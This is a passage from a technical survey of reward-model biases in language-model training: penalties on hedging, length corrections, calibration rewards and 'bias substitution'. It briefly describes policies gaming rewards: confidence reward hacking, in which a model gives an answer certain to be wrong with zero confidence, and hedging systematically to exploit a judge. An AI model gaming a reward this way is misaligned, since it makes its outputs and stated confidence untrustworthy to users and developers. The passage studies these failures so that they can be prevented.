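Here hedge(y) is 1 for a hedged answer and 0 for a direct one, and q(x, y) is the quality of the answer apart from the hedge. "Canberra" should score higher without the hedge, which requires a negative w(x), while "Sydney" should score higher with it, which requires a positive w(x). Both answer the same prompt, so they share one weight. A weight of zero never ranks the worse version of an answer higher, but it gives a direct wrong answer the same score as a hedged one. The full ranking requires a weight that changes with the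 answer's chance of being correct, which the reward model must estimate from the prompt and response together.

The ranking also leaves open how unsure a policy should be before it hedges. Let a be the score that a correct answer loses by hedging, and b the score that a wrong answer gains. If the policy's answer has probability p of being correct, hedging raises its expected score when (1 − p) · b is greater than p · a, which means

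p < b / (a + b)

For example, suppose a confident correct answer scores 4, a hedged correct answer 3.4, a hedged wrong answer 1.4 and a confident wrong answer 0. Hedging then lowers the score of a correct answer by a = 0.6 and raises the score of a wrong one by b = 1.4, so the policy should hedge whenever it is less than 70% sure. Scores of 4, 3.8, 1.8 and 0 keep the same ranking but raise the threshold to 90%.

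The prompt can help to set this threshold. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) argue that confident wording needs less support in a system built for entertainment than in one built for critical tasks. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) turns this idea into a reward for questions with known answers, in which a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −λ. Declining to answer has the higher expected reward when confidence is below λ/(1 + λ). The paper suggests a λ of 1 for homework help, which puts the threshold at 50%, and 100 for medical diagnosis, which puts it at 99%. A developer can choose λ from the context alone, but still needs a reference answer to score the response.

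### A mild preference and a large penalty

Zhou and colleagues tested the older reward model DeBERTa on questions about countries' capitals, comparing 30 phrasings that language models commonly use. Plain statements averaged a score of 4.03, statements with confident markers such as "I'm 100% certain" averaged 0.82, and hedged statements averaged −1.86.

Zhou and colleagues then looked for the source of the penalty in four datasets used to train this reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Markers of confidence were also more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). In direct comparisons, annotators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than confident ones. They conclude that annotators dislike hedges rather than favour confidence.

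The penalty for hedging in the scores is much larger than the preference against it in the labels. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a 5.89-point gap between a plain statement and a hedged one means the plain one is predicted to win 99.7% of the time. The comparison is loose because the texts in the datasets are much longer than the answers about capitals. But Singhal and colleagues found a similar pattern for length, where a mild preference in the labels became a strong one in the scores.

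Annotators may have had a good reason for their choices, since a hedge can be a sign of a worse answer. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine language models to mark their certainty on multiple-choice questions, 53% of the answers with confident markers were correct, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. A reward model that can't judge correctness could therefore improve its predictions by giving hedged answers lower scores. But when developers train a policy on those scores, deleting a hedge raises the score without making the answer more likely to be correct. A length penalty could further reward deleting hedges, since that also shortens the answer.

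Readers treat plain statements much like confident ones. In an experiment with 25 participants, people relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openly confident ones. When statements were hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

Other participants played a 50-question game in which an assistant's wording usually matched its accuracy. Five of the first 20 answers were confident but wrong for one group, and hedged but correct for another. On the questions where the wording did match, the first group went on to make the right decision 86% of the time and the second group 98%. Misplaced confidence therefore harmed later decisions more than misplaced doubt did, which is a reason to make b large relative to a.

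Language models still hedge too little to warn readers of most errors. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%, so a hedge is only weak evidence of an error.

The same study includes prompts that leave out what the question refers to, which gives models a reason to hedge. When models answered these prompts anyway, they were wrong 52.0% of the time. They hedged 27.3% of these wrong answers, compared with 22.3% of wrong answers to complete prompts, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of 471 answers stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context. These models seem to make little use of uncertainty even when it is visible in the prompt.

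### Different hedges in different datasets

The penalty on hedging also varies with the source of the preferences. Movva and colleagues estimated, in percentage points, how several kinds of hedged or definite wording change a response's chance of winning at a given length.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
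| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| PRISM | Declines to give a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the person's preferences and circumstances | +1 |

A reward model trained on Reddit's votes would learn to favour definitive answers, while one trained on PRISM would learn to mark down definitive opinions. The contrast is partly due to differences between the features. "I don't know", "people disagree about this" and "it depends on your budget" all avoid a definite answer, but for different reasons. "It depends on your budget" may be the most accurate reply to a question about where to go on holiday, because the uncertainty is about what the person wants rather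 than about the facts.

The HH-RLHF feature combines uncertainty with deflection, and annotators may have objected mainly to the deflection. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on these labels may learn to avoid expressing uncertainty altogether instead of helping where it can. Their figures can't test the ideal ranking because their data exclude questions with objectively correct answers.

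### Newer reward models

*One Bias After Another* tests the ranking on four sets of questions with known answers, covering school mathematics, academic subjects, general knowledge and mixed reasoning tasks. The researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before an answer and compared its score with the direct version's. The table shows averages over the four sets. The last column gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, when the correct answer is hedged and the wrong one is direct.

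| Reward model | Prefers hedged wrong answer to direct wrong answer | Prefers hedged correct answer to direct wrong answer | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 34% | 40% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 |

An ideal reward model would score 100% in the first two columns. All five models preferred the direct version of a wrong answer overall. Across the 20 combinations of model and question set, the only exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B on general knowledge, where it preferred the hedged version 62.6% of the time. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. DeBERTa's accuracy fell the least, but it was close to chance on these questions anyway.

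With scores like these, b is usually negative, so a policy trained on them would gain nothing on average from hedging, however uncertain its answer was. The test used one fixed phrase, though, and a reward model might not penalize a more specific hedge, such as a note about which fact is in doubt.

### Removing the hedging direction

The researchers then removed a hedging direction from each reward model's internal state, using the same projection as for length. To see whether the effect depended on whether the model could tell the correct answer from the wrong one, they split the questions by whether it had ranked the direct correct answer above the wrong one. The table shows how often each model scored the direct version of the correct answer higher than the hedged version, again averaged over the four sets.

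| Reward model | Ranked correctly, before | Ranked correctly, after | Ranked wrongly, before | Ranked wrongly, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 70% | 59% | 54% | 40% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 99% | 63% | 91% | 39% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 97% | 68% | 92% | 48% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 95% | 72% | 74% | 33% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 98% | 65% | 94% | 39% |

Before the change, all five models preferred the direct version more often than not, even when they had scored the correct answer below a wrong one. The three Skywork models did so more than 90% of the time. After the change, the models still preferred the direct version when they had ranked the answers correctly, but on average they preferred the hedged version when they had ranked them wrongly. In mathematics, however, Skywork-Qwen-8B still preferred the direct version 61% of the time after ranking the answers wrongly.

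This suggests that the reward models had already learned to score hedges according to how likely the answer seemed, but a general penalty on hedging mostly hid this. One possible explanation is that a hedge makes the score depend less on the answer that follows. Hedging would then lower the score of a good answer and raise the score of a bad one, as the ideal ranking requires.

The correction depends on which answer the reward model rates as correct, and that rating may be wrong. If a model wrongly rates Sydney as the capital of Australia, it will tend to score "Canberra" higher when it is hedged. Even after the correction, the models scored a hedged wrong answer above a direct one in only 46% to 70% of cases, though this was well above the earlier figures. Hedging a correct answer now changed accuracy by less than four points in every model.

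On RewardBench 2, average accuracy stayed at about 70%. In the 257 cases where the reward models changed their choice, GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred responses as more uncertain (3.29 compared with 2.40 on a scale of 1 to 10). The size of the scores changed much more than the rankings, and in one Skywork model the average gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank from 20.2 points to 5.2. With the same β, the corrected scores would therefore push the policy much less during training.

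A second experiment used labels instead of phrases. The researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and recorded which label scored highest. They then measured the rank correlation between that label and whether the reward model could pick out the correct answer. Before any correction, the correlation ranged from 0.00 for DeBERTa to 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B.

Removing the directions for the labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing them at half strength left the correlation in Skywork-Llama-8B at 0.35. Full removal can evidently take out useful information along with the bias when a reward model already connects confidence with correctness.

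### Training on stated confidence

Another approach is to teach the reward model when confidence is appropriate. Leng, Huang and colleagues (*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, 2024) first added confidence scores from 0 to 10 to responses in RewardBench. When two copies of a response had different confidence scores, reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher one, whether people had originally chosen or rejected that response.

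Their first remedy, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on copies of this kind. For each preference pair, the loss is

−ln σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − ln σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

The chosen response should score higher when it states high confidence, and the rejected one when it states low confidence. A fixed bonus for confidence would help with the first comparison and hurt equally in the second, so the loss is lowest when that bonus is zero. To lower the loss further, the reward model has to relate the stated confidence to the quality of the response. But "chosen" only means better than the alternative, so if both responses are wrong, the method still teaches the reward model to favour high confidence in one of them. Leng and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping pairs with a clear difference in score.

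Their second remedy, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward during policy training:

new reward = r̂ + 2 · (r̂ − m) · (s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the score of the response without its confidence statement, m is a running average of such scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 points to a response that scores 1 point above the average and takes 0.8 points from one that scores 1 point below it.

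This calculation compares scores across prompts, but preference training doesn't make those comparisons reliable. It compares pairs of responses to the same prompt, so a bonus f(x) that depends only on the prompt cancels. In PPO-C, the bonus is part of r̂ − m, which is multiplied by the stated confidence, so it doesn't cancel. A prompt that happens to produce high scores would therefore encourage confidence even in wrong answers.

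Both methods nonetheless reduced calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, when the model answered without reasoning first. The AUC is the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Policy | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
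| Before policy training | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.589 |
| Standard reward | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.582 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.557 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.584 |

Calibration error fell by as much as three-quarters, but the AUC did not improve. A policy that gave every answer 77% confidence would have almost no calibration error on this test, but readers couldn't use its confidence to decide which answers to check. So the policies mostly became less confident overall, without getting better at giving wrong answers lower confidence than right ones. The AUC did improve on some other tests. For example, PPO-M raised it from 0.52 to 0.60 for Mistral 7B reasoning through school maths problems.

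### Rewards that check the answer

When the correct answer is known, a reward can compare stated confidence with the outcome and needs no preference labels. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, and it then comes to p². An honest policy therefore also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

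Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a policy could get a perfect score by choosing an answer certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score, another standard measure, brings this problem back. An answer with a 30% chance of being correct would then have an expected reward of about −0.31, while an answer certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, would earn 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this behaviour confidence reward hacking, shows that it can arise on practical datasets and derives conditions for rewards that prevent it.

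Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so the appropriate confidence depended on the information available. A reward for correctness alone produced 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37. Adding the Brier term to the reward produced 62.1% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.03. The AUC rose from 0.50 to 0.69, meaning that stated confidence better separated correct answers from mistakes. On six other datasets, the average AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.50 under the correctness-only reward.

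More recent work builds on the same score. *RL-ARC* (2026), for instance, uses both the confidence a model states during its reasoning and the confidence it gives with its answer. These methods work best where an answer can be checked automatically. For advice about a career or a difficult friendship, a reward model or a judge would have to estimate whether the answer was right, which could reintroduce a bias toward confident answers into the reward.

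### From a number to a phrase

Most people who ask a question expect the answer's confidence to be expressed in words rather than as a percentage. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a way to convert a percentage into words. It uses a collection of hedging expressions, each with a distribution of the confidence that a group of language models perceives in it. A language model then rewrites an answer using expressions that match the intended confidence. A developer could therefore train a model to decide how sure to be, using a reward like Damani's, and choose the wording afterwards. However, people may read the same phrases differently from language models.

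Rewarding hedges is also risky, because a policy can use them to avoid committing to anything. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, tries to prevent them from exploiting the judge by hedging systematically. Each caption has an allowance of uncertain phrases that grows with its length, and every phrase beyond the allowance multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra phrases leave 61% of the reward. The allowance is the same for a blurred photograph as for a sharp one if the captions are equally long.

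## Whether a corrected score survives training

Most of the tests so far measure how a reward model ranks a fixed set of responses. Policy training is a harder test because the policy writes new responses and keeps changing them to increase the reward. A small error in how the reward model weights length can then make every answer longer, and a correction for length can change other properties of the answers.

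### From a slope to an answer length

The two-task example gives an idea of the sizes involved. Suppose the reference model's answers average 200 tokens on both explanations and factual questions, with a roughly normal distribution and a standard deviation of 50. Suppose also that length is the only thing that affects the score, at w points per token. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each length L by exp(wL/β), which gives

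exp(−(L − 200)²/(2 · 50²)) · exp(wL/β)

Completing the square turns this into another normal distribution, with the same standard deviation and a mean of

200 + w · 50²/β

With β at 0.2, a slope of 1 point per 100 tokens adds 125 tokens to the average answer.

| Slopes in the reward | Explanations | Facts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| One slope for all prompts | 251 | 251 | 251 |
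| Correct slope for each task type | 373 | 149 | 261 |
| Separate slopes learned from balanced data | 323 | 99 | 211 |

The pooled slope adds about 51 tokens to every answer. The correct slopes add about 173 tokens to explanations and remove about 51 from factual answers. The overall average is 251 tokens with the pooled slope and 261 with the correct slopes, so a developer who tracked only average length would hardly notice the difference. The average that Bu and colleagues report for their policy has the same limitation.

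In the formula, the shift also depends on the variance of the starting model's answer lengths. Halving the standard deviation from 50 to 25 would make every shift a quarter as large. The same reward model can therefore lengthen one policy's answers considerably and another's very little.

Correcting the reward for length also shifts other features that vary with length. If length and another feature are jointly normal under the reference model, a slope on length changes the feature's average by w times their covariance, divided by β. Suppose the number of hedging phrases per answer has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with length, since hedges take up words. The covariance is then 25. Removing the pooled slope from the reward shortens the average answer by 51 tokens, but it also removes about one hedging phrase from every two answers, which makes the policy less cautious.

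### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues found a similar side effect in real training. Their policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, and their reward model was Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models from the earlier tests of length and hedging. The prompts came from UltraFeedback. They trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward included a length penalty:

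reward = r(x, y) − λ · tokens/100

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran 600 training steps with each of four random seeds at each setting.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of confidence for correctness | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

TriviaQA consists of factual questions that the model answers in its own words. Accuracy did not change on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Sycophancy, measured by how often the model flipped its answer, showed no statistically significant change. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the level of the untrained policy, so the penalty caused the damage rather than RLHF in general.

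The researchers call this outcome bias substitution. The penalty reduced the reward for length, and training pushed the model harder towards confident wording, another feature that the reward model favours. Deleting a hedge raises the reward both by shortening the response and by making it sound more confident.

That account fits the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy. Confidence rose by only four points, while accuracy fell by 15. A simpler explanation is that accuracy may have fallen because shorter answers give a small model less room to work towards the right fact, which would matter less on a multiple-choice test. If so, the penalty overcorrected for length, and the higher confidence was a side effect. Another run that held stated confidence constant could help separate the two explanations. The experiment covers only one policy, one reward model and one set of training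 prompts.

The run also shows the limits of the formula for average length. With a penalty of 0.08 points per token and the β of 0.02 that the researchers used, a policy with a standard deviation of 50 tokens should shorten its answers by 10,000 tokens, which is impossible. The real policy shortened them by 34, because cutting too much would have lowered its quality score and because training stopped long before the optimum. The formula can therefore indicate the direction and relative size of the pressure on length, but it can't predict how much the length will change in a given run.

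For task types, the main limitation is that the penalty used the same λ for every prompt, so the experiment doesn't test whether a prompt-conditioned weight also causes substitution. The covariance rule suggests that it could. Replacing the pooled slope with the correct slope for each task lowers the weight on length by 0.81 points per 100 tokens for facts and raises it by 0.98 for explanations. In the hedging example, factual answers would lose about one hedging phrase each, twice as many as if the developer removed length from the score, and explanations would gain about 1.2. The average over both tasks would rise by only 0.1, so a developer would have to measure hedging separately for each type of task to notice the change.

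### Classes of outcome

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two optimal policies with the same starting model, one that maximises the original score and one that maximises the corrected score. The class depends on whether the two policies differ in true quality, and on whether they differ in any spurious feature other than the targeted one.

| True quality | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
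|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | Silent non-operation | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The GRPO result belongs in the bottom right cell because accuracy fell and confidence rose. Substitution here includes any change in another spurious feature, even a welcome one, as long as true quality doesn't rise. For example, a length penalty that also reduced flattery and left quality unchanged would count as neutral substitution.

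Overcorrection can occur either because the correction is too strong or because it removes something that made answers better. To find out which, a developer can apply a fraction of the correction and increase it from 0 to 1. If some fraction improves on the original score, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the feature contained useful information.

In the two-task example, this test gives opposite results for the two tasks. Removing any part of the pooled slope of 0.41 increases the error for explanations, where the correct slope is 1.39, and reduces it for facts, where the correct slope is −0.41. A test that combined the two tasks would show only the net change in error.

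Whether a correction succeeds or does harm can also depend on the data developers fit it to. For example, human raters and language-model judges may link length to flattery in different ways, so the same method might succeed when fitted to one group's labels but do harm when fitted to the other's.

### Why a benchmark can't identify the outcome

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from a benchmark's fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection, even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every response.

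In their proof, a reward model adds up three features of a response: its length, a second spurious feature, and its true quality. The correction removes length from the sum. In the benchmark's responses the three features are unrelated, so the correction appears to work perfectly. The proof applies the same reward model and correction to four starting policies, which differ only in how length is related to the other two features in their answers. The table shows the results with β at 1 and each feature measured in standard deviations. In the third row, the proof needs only some small positive correlation between length and quality, and 0.1 is an example.

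| Outcome | Correlation of length with quality | Correlation of length with second feature | Change in quality | Change in second feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Contaminated success | −0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Harmful substitution | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Overcorrection | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

The changes follow from the covariance rule. Removing the credit for length makes answers shorter and reduces whatever correlates with length in the policy's answers. Quality therefore falls if the policy's longer answers are its better ones, and rises if they are its worse ones. The second feature declines here, but a feature that is more common in short answers, as confident wording may be, would increase. The benchmark scores are identical in all four rows because they depend on the benchmark's responses, not the policy's.

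The proof relies on a difference between the benchmark's responses and the starting policy's. A developer who knows β can estimate what training would do by scoring a sample of the starting policy's answers and weighting each one by exp(score/β). This estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy often produces answers that the starting policy rarely produces.

The result shows that a better benchmark score doesn't guarantee a better policy after training, but benchmark scores can still be informative. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise, optimised policies against each one, and judged the results using other reward models as the standard of true quality. The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and the quality of the results was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for policy training. Choosing a reward model by its benchmark score is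 therefore better than choosing at random, but reward models with similar accuracy still led to noticeably different results.

### Evidence that would settle it

The same paper proves that a developer can identify the outcome by also examining the answers of the two trained policies. This half of the result is close to true by definition, since the classes depend on changes in those answers and the developer is now measuring the changes directly. Its practical value is as a list of things to report:

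1. Train a policy briefly on the corrected score, or use best-of-N, and do the same with the original score.
2. Estimate the change in true quality with a judge that doesn't share the reward model's criteria.
3. Measure features that the correction did not target, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
4. Report the spread of the scores before and after the correction, because the scale of the scores affects training.
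5. Repeat the comparison with at least two starting models from different families.

Good results on every item cover only the features the developer measured. The second item is also hard to assess for requests that need a reward model. If people can't agree on how good a piece of advice is, the judge's estimate may be as biased as the score.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias and found that none reported enough to establish success in this sense. In five of them, true quality fell in at least one setting. Another 12 measured trained or selected outputs and found an improvement, but did not track other spurious features fully enough to rule out substitution. The other 13 did not measure the change in output quality. None of the 30 measured confidence in the policy's outputs, although a length correction is likely to affect it.

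These counts show what researchers did not measure, and an unmeasured side effect may not exist. A correlation between two features shows where substitution could occur, but researchers have to train a model to find out whether it does. For example, in a separate analysis of 14,375 replies by eight language models to Reddit posts in which the poster was at fault, replies that endorsed the poster were 124.5 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for model and prompt. A length penalty might therefore be expected to increase sycophancy, but sycophancy did not change reliably in the GRPO runs.

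### Corrections fitted over many prompts

Testing a corrected score with best-of-N sampling takes less compute than training a policy. Best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, so differences between prompts don't affect which answer is chosen. But many length corrections, including Huang and colleagues' post-hoc calibration, fit the relation between score and length over responses to many prompts. *One Bias After Another* argues that such a fit can remove the correlation between score and length across the whole collection while leaving or reversing it within each prompt.

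For example, suppose half the prompts ask for explanations and receive answers averaging 400 tokens, while the other half ask for facts and receive answers averaging 200. Within each group, answer lengths have a standard deviation of 50 tokens. The reward model gives no weight to length but adds 2 points to any answer to an explanation prompt. This bonus depends only on the prompt, so it has no effect on best-of-N or on the trained policy.

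Long answers mostly come from explanation prompts and have high scores, so a straight line fitted to all the responses rises by 0.8 points per 100 tokens. Subtracting this line reduces the overall correlation between length and score to zero. But within each prompt, where length previously had no effect, 100 extra tokens now lower the score by 0.8 points. With β at 0.2, training on the corrected score would shorten every answer by 100 tokens.

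The experiments on real reward models follow this pattern. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote 64 answers to each of 512 prompts from AlpacaEval, and the researchers compared the calibration with their own projection method. Calibration reduced the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But within prompts the average size rose from 0.10 to 0.12, and all four newer reward models now favoured shorter answers. On 807 maths questions from GSM8K, all five reward models favoured longer answers after calibration, perhaps because answers to harder questions tend to be longer and worse.

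The projection reduced the within-prompt correlation to an average size of 0.035 on AlpacaEval and 0.007 on GSM8K. For AlpacaEval, the researchers found the length direction by comparing the two longest and two shortest of 64 answers to the same prompt, so differences between prompts largely cancelled out. The table shows the quality of the selected answers. The win rates compare each corrected reward model's choices with its original ones, so 50% means no change.

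| Reward model | AlpacaEval win rate, calibration | AlpacaEval win rate, projection | GSM8K accuracy, original | GSM8K accuracy, calibration | GSM8K accuracy, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50.4% | 54.4% | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 51.2% | 51.8% | 65.8% | 66.2% | 65.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 48.2% | 51.7% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 48.7% | 46.2% | 71.5% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
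| Skywork-Llama-8B | 50.1% | 51.5% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.5% |

The projection did better overall, but the gains were small. In mathematics, all of the average improvement came from DeBERTa, the oldest and weakest model. On AlpacaEval, the projection brought AllenAI-Llama-8B's correlation with length close to zero, from −0.061 to −0.011, but the model's choices got worse, so removing the influence of length doesn't guarantee better answers. The win rates are also uncertain, because AlpacaEval adjusts for length with a single rule for all prompts. *One Bias After Another* acknowledges that this adjustment has a weakness similar to the calibration's.

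A developer can avoid the pooling problem by subtracting each prompt's average length and score before fitting the correction, much as Mahmoud and colleagues did before relating length to rubric scores. This still produces a single slope for all tasks, so it has the same drawback as balancing the data. In the two-task example, subtracting the average slope of 0.49 from the correct slopes would leave 0.90 for explanations and −0.90 for facts.

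The average correlation within prompts would still be close to zero, because the positive and negative values cancel. The figures for the projection are also averages of signed correlations over many prompts. They show that the reward models no longer generally prefer longer or shorter answers to the same prompt, but they can't rule out that length still affects scores on particular kinds of prompt.

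### Letting quality set the direction

In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (September 2026), Weng, Bi and colleagues change how training uses the reward model's scores, without changing the reward model itself. Their method builds on the way GRPO and similar algorithms update a policy. These algorithms give each answer in a group an advantage, which in the simplest version is its score minus the group's average. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

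A length penalty on the scores can reverse these signs. Suppose four answers to one prompt have the scores and lengths below, and a developer subtracts 0.3 points per 100 tokens.

| Answer | Score | Tokens | Advantage from quality | Advantage with length penalty | Advantage with QGLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 400 | +0.30 | −0.15 | +0.30 |
| B | 0.8 | 200 | +0.20 | +0.35 | +0.37 |
| C | 0.5 | 300 | −0.10 | −0.25 | −0.10 |
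| D | 0.2 | 100 | −0.40 | +0.05 | −0.40 |

With the penalty, training discourages the best answer and encourages the worst. The last column shows the researchers' alternative, quality-gated length advantage shaping (QGLAS):

1. Compute the advantages from quality alone. Only answers with a positive advantage, here A and B, can receive a bonus for length.
2. Average the lengths of those answers to get a target, here 300 tokens.
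3. Give a bonus to each favoured answer below the target. The bonus grows with the amount saved and reaches its maximum when the answer is half the target length.
4. Make the bonus larger when the favoured answers have similar scores, and smaller when quality clearly separates them.

B gets a bonus of 0.17 and overtakes A, because the two are close in quality and B is half as long. D is the shortest answer but scores too low to get a bonus. No advantage changes sign.

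Weng and colleagues measured how often sign reversals happen in practice by applying an existing method, GR³, to stored training data. GR³ divides each score by a factor that grows with length. It reversed the sign of 5% of advantages when a learned reward model supplied the scores, 12% when a language model gave an overall rating, and 19% when a judge used rubrics. When the researchers converted the same scores to pass or fail, fewer than 1% reversed. Graded scores often differ only slightly within a group, so a small adjustment for length can move an answer from one side of the average to the other.

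The reversals affect quality. On a Qwen3-4B policy, GR³ kept 75.5% of the quality gain that training without length control produced. Setting the reversed advantages to zero raised this to 86.8% with almost the same reduction in length. QGLAS kept 102%, but a version with a fixed bonus strength kept 82%, so the size of the bonus matters as well as the direction of the update.

The main experiments used 13,000 open-ended prompts and the same Skywork reward model as the GRPO experiment on confidence. The table gives scores on the two parts of Arena-Hard-v2, a chat benchmark on which GPT-4.1 judged the answers. GRLC is another method that adds length to the scores.

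| Training | Qwen, hard prompts | Tokens | Qwen, creative writing | Tokens | GLM, hard prompts | GLM, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.6 | 6,823 | 16.5 | 2,004 | 28.3 | 47.5 |
| Quality only | 21.0 | 7,149 | 48.2 | 2,638 | 60.2 | 80.6 |
| GR³ | 17.1 | 5,296 | 45.5 | 1,774 | 50.0 | 78.8 |
| GRLC | 20.1 | 5,447 | 42.5 | 1,668 | 49.2 | 77.9 |
| QGLAS | 20.4 | 5,379 | 50.5 | 1,723 | 59.3 | 81.8 |

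Compared with quality-only training, QGLAS shortened Qwen's output on hard prompts by 25% and lowered its score by 0.6 points. On creative writing, it shortened the output by 35% and raised the score by 2.3 points. GLM-4.7-Flash, a larger model, also lost slightly on hard prompts and gained slightly on creative writing. A weaker setting of QGLAS raised Qwen's creative writing score to 53.1 with 1,914 tokens, while the strongest setting lowered it to 43.6 with 1,281. Quality-only training seems to have made the stories longer than the judge preferred, but shortening them too much lowered the score. On hard prompts, every setting scored slightly below quality-only training.

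These results suggest that the best amount of shortening differs between tasks, although the comparison with quality-only training is not conclusive. With a second judge, the gain on creative writing shrank from 2.3 points to 0.6. There is stronger evidence that QGLAS improves on GR³ and GRLC, since it won direct comparisons with both, on both kinds of prompt and with all three training seeds. The token counts include the model's reasoning before its answer, so they don't measure how much shorter the visible answers became.

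QGLAS adapts to the prompt in one respect, because it takes the target length from the favoured answers to that prompt. But this works only if the reward model favours the right answers. If it scores four padded answers to a factual question above a direct one, the target length comes from the padded answers and the direct one gets no bonus. QGLAS also never rewards extra length, so explanations become longer only if the quality score favours more detail.

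Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a useful quality score. QGLAS preserves the direction of every update, including mistaken ones. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, quality-only training had already lowered GLM's score from 53.0 to 40.1, and QGLAS lowered it slightly further, to 39.0.

The rule also does not prevent bias substitution. Between two favoured answers with nearly equal scores, the shorter one gets the larger bonus, and deleting a hedge is an easy way to shorten an answer. The evaluation covers instruction following, hard prompts and creative writing. It does not cover stated confidence or factual recall, the two measures that got worse when a flat penalty shortened answers under the same reward model.
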